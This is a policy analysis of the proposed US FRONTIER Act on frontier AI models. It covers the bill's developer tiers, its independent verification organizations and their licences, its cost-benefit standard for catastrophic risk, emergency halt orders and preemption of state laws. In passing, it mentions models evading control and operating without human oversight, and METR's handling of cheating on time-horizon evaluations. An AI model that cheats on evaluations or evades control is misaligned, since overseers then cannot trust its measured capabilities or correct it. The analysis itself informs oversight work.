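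The sponsors then split up the draft and put the rules for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

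On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version of the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. By late November Trahan had not released the revised text, so the July version was still the only complete one.

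### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

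| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

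Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill but sees gaps in these thresholds. A research company with no revenue could spend far more than $10 billion without needing an IVO. The government could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power might escape the law altogether.

### Benefits against catastrophic risk

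An IVO must decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

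Two competent IVOs could easily apply this standard differently. Suppose a model called Heron is likely to bring $30 billion of benefits a year. One IVO, Alder, estimates that Heron's safeguards leave a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so Alder finds the safeguards adequate. Another IVO, Birch, estimates the chance at 1 in 20. That makes the expected loss $50 billion a year, so Birch finds the safeguards inadequate. A fiftyfold disagreement is plausible. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied by a factor of about 25 depending on how METR treated cheating, and the chance of an unprecedented disaster is much harder to measure.

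They could also disagree about the benefits. The bill does not specify whether to count all of Heron's benefits or only those it adds to what existing models provide. If a rival's model is nearly as good, Heron might add only $500 million of benefits, and it would fail even on Alder's estimate of the risk. An IVO would probably have to get much of its information about benefits from the developer, which has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

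The standard also becomes easier to meet as models become more useful. A model with $500 billion of expected benefits could pass despite a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $4 trillion disaster. Once the benefits outweigh the risk, the definition does not require any further safeguard, even a cheap one that would halve the risk. A fixed limit on risk would avoid this, but Congress would have to choose the limit, and a low one could block a model that would save many lives.

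Fathom (2026), which also sponsored SB 813, praises the bill for setting one public standard without writing any testing method into law. This flexibility is sensible, but each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so IVOs could follow the same standard and still reach different verdicts. Under the bill, the government must write minimum requirements for assessments, which could reduce these differences.

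### Licences, access and reports

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate before granting a licence.

The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence, uses obsolete methods or seriously departs from its plan. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified falls short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look for faults, but it could also lead them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness instead of concentrating on the most important ones.

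The developer chooses its IVO and must give it timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer can impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the IVO's report must describe any important limits on its access. METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol under much weaker terms.

The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. Each report starts a series of deadlines:

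1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot keep an unwelcome finding from the government.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within seven days of that reply, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report.

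If an IVO concludes that new information or changes to a model have invalidated an earlier finding, it has seven days to send both sides a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. The Under Secretary must receive the developer's response within 21 days of the supplemental report.

The bill requires the developer to answer the IVO's recommendations but does not clearly require it to carry them out. A developer could reply that it would do nothing, receive an opinion that this was inadequate, and still meet every deadline. Regulations might fix this, since the bill mentions rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's revision would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards,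 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

### Who can stop a model

A developer could release a model the day after its IVO found its safeguards inadequate. It would have to publish a report on the model, including its own risk assessments, by the time of release, but it would not need anyone's approval. An IVO would therefore have less power over a frontier model than private certifiers have over Wi-Fi devices such as baby monitors.

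Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model, by issuing an emergency order. An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but would have no deadline for deciding whether to act.

Suppose Alder refers Heron on 4 October 2029 and the Secretary issues a provisional order the next day. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The developer has until 15 October to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, the Secretary must rule by 14 November. The provisional order lapses on 19 November, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a written finding. A final order lasts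 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges.

These deadlines are much shorter than those for FINRA appeals. The Secretary makes the decision, which should avoid most of the constitutional problems that arise when a private body can shut a company out of a market.

The bill is less clear about when a risk is imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which need only be a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this might cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon today. The Secretary, a political appointee, could then halt almost any leading model, subject to later court review. Fathom appears to read the power to halt a model more narrowly, as a last resort, which would leave the Secretary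 unable to do anything about most failed assessments.

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. This would limit improvised holds like those of summer 2026, but officials might avoid this limit by citing another reason. On 12 June, for example, the government used an export control directive to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable for people who were not American citizens, CSIS reports.

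Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government itself to review models before release. His American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. He is probably right about the clearances, but the agency would need many more specialists to meet the bill's deadlines.

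### The first assessment and the six-month cycle

If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have 180 days, until 28 August 2027, to write the licensing rules. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. If an IVO with room for a client received one on 1 March 2028, very large developers would have a year, until 1 March 2029, to hire an IVO. If the six months for the first report ran from that date, the report would be due by 1 September 2029, two and a half years after enactment. Even if the first licence were granted on 28 August 2027, with the rules, a developer could wait until the end of February 2029 for its first report.

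This delay gives reviewers time to hire and train staff, which should help avoid a queue like the one for European medical devices. But a single IVO with room for one client would start the delay period for every very large developer. The other developers might find no reviewer available and face fines of up to $1 million a day for not having one.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could have much the same effect as a ban. Under the July text, developers could still release models without an IVO's approval, so a shortage would mainly delay reports and expose developers to fines. It would be a serious problem if release required that approval.

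Six months is also a long time between reports on a frontier developer. Suppose Anthropic already had an IVO in 2026 that reported on 31 January and 31 July, with its next report due on 31 January 2027.

| Event at Anthropic | Date in 2026 | Time until the next regular report |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of an early Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | About five months |
| Restricted release of Mythos | April | More than three months |
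| Fable in use | By 12 June | At least seven weeks |
| Release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Five months |

The regular reports would have come too late to influence any of these releases, unless the July report covered the September models in advance. The IVO could have reported more often, and it would probably have had to file a supplemental report on Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. But it could have filed that report only after learning about the model. The bill covers risks from internal use and gives the IVO access on request, but does not require a developer to tell its IVO when it starts using a new model. Requiring notice would be a simple improvement.

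### Safeguards against capture

King argues that competition would reward good IVOs, because no developer wants a reviewer known for being slow or incompetent. King is probably right about slowness, but credit rating agencies and car inspectors became more lenient when they faced more competition. King also relies on the threat of losing a licence, which works only if the government can detect false passes.

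The bill forbids financial ties between developers and the auditors who check their compliance each year, and bans any payment to those auditors that depends on the result. It has no such bans for IVOs, though their judgement matters more, and leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Regulations could add the same bans, but assigning reviewers to developers would probably need a change to the bill.

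The most useful safeguard may be the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an IVO's findings. This would allow back-checks by a different IVO, but the bill does not require a minimum number of them or set aside money for them. Developers' registration fees cover only the cost of registration. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to King.

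The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. It would not have to measure how long reviews take, how often IVOs disagree or how many unsafe models they pass. The public could not easily work this out either, because developers could redact trade secrets and details of their safeguards from the published reports, and the government's copies would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The Under Secretary could choose to measure consistency, since officials could compare the full reports.

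IVOs would have very few clients. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). If five developers shared three IVOs, at least one IVO would have no more than one client, and it could lose all its work under the law by upsetting that client.

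The bill also removes most of an IVO's risk of being sued. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If Alder knowingly hid a fault in Heron and a cyberattack then destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue Alder. The bill forbids an IVO to lie in its reports but sets no fine for lying, although other federal laws on false statements might apply.

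Some protection is reasonable, because a single billion-dollar claim would bankrupt most evaluators, and few would apply for a licence on those terms. But the immunity is broader than it needs to be, since a cap on damages would also protect IVOs from ruin while still putting some of their money at risk, as well as their licences. Developers would get no such immunity, though they would have under the early version of SB 813.

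The FRONTIER Act also drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that an employee could report a serious incident through the bill's confidential channel and still lose their job for it. The omission is worrying because an IVO would depend on the developer's staff to tell it where to look, and designees on the 737 MAX knew of dangers that never reached the FAA.

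### Displacing state laws

The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people and companies use AI, and protect minors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. SB 813 would probably survive, since it does not require developers to do anything.

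Supporters of a single national rule say that separate state laws would duplicate paperwork and might contradict one another. A technology trade group estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes, that estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers displacing far more state law than this bill would. The complaint about duplication is fair, but contradiction seems a smaller problem so far, because CSIS found that the main state laws share the same core requirements.

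Critics worry about losing protections that already exist. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, ARI welcomes some of the changes since the draft but still objects to displacing state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it was harmful overall because of its effect on state laws. King reports that Bullock later called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

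States have also tried requirements that Congress has not. Legislators removed mandatory outside review from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law. Illinois kept outside review in its own law, which requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

The federal bill could create a one-year gap in regulation. If it became law on 1 March 2027, its limit on state laws would apply at once, since the bill sets no later date, but its requirements for safety frameworks and yearly audits would not take effect until 1 March 2028. A state might argue that the limit on "new" obligations covers only those it adopts later, but Trahan's office names existing state laws. Congress could close the gap by leaving each state law in force until the matching federal duty begins.

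Trahan's November outline goes further and would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that stopped states from adopting stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Allowing stricter state laws would preserve the Illinois audits, but a very large developer might then need a state audit, a federal compliance audit and an IVO. All three would draw on the same few dozen evaluation organizations, so Congress would do well to let one audit satisfy both governments where their requirements overlap.
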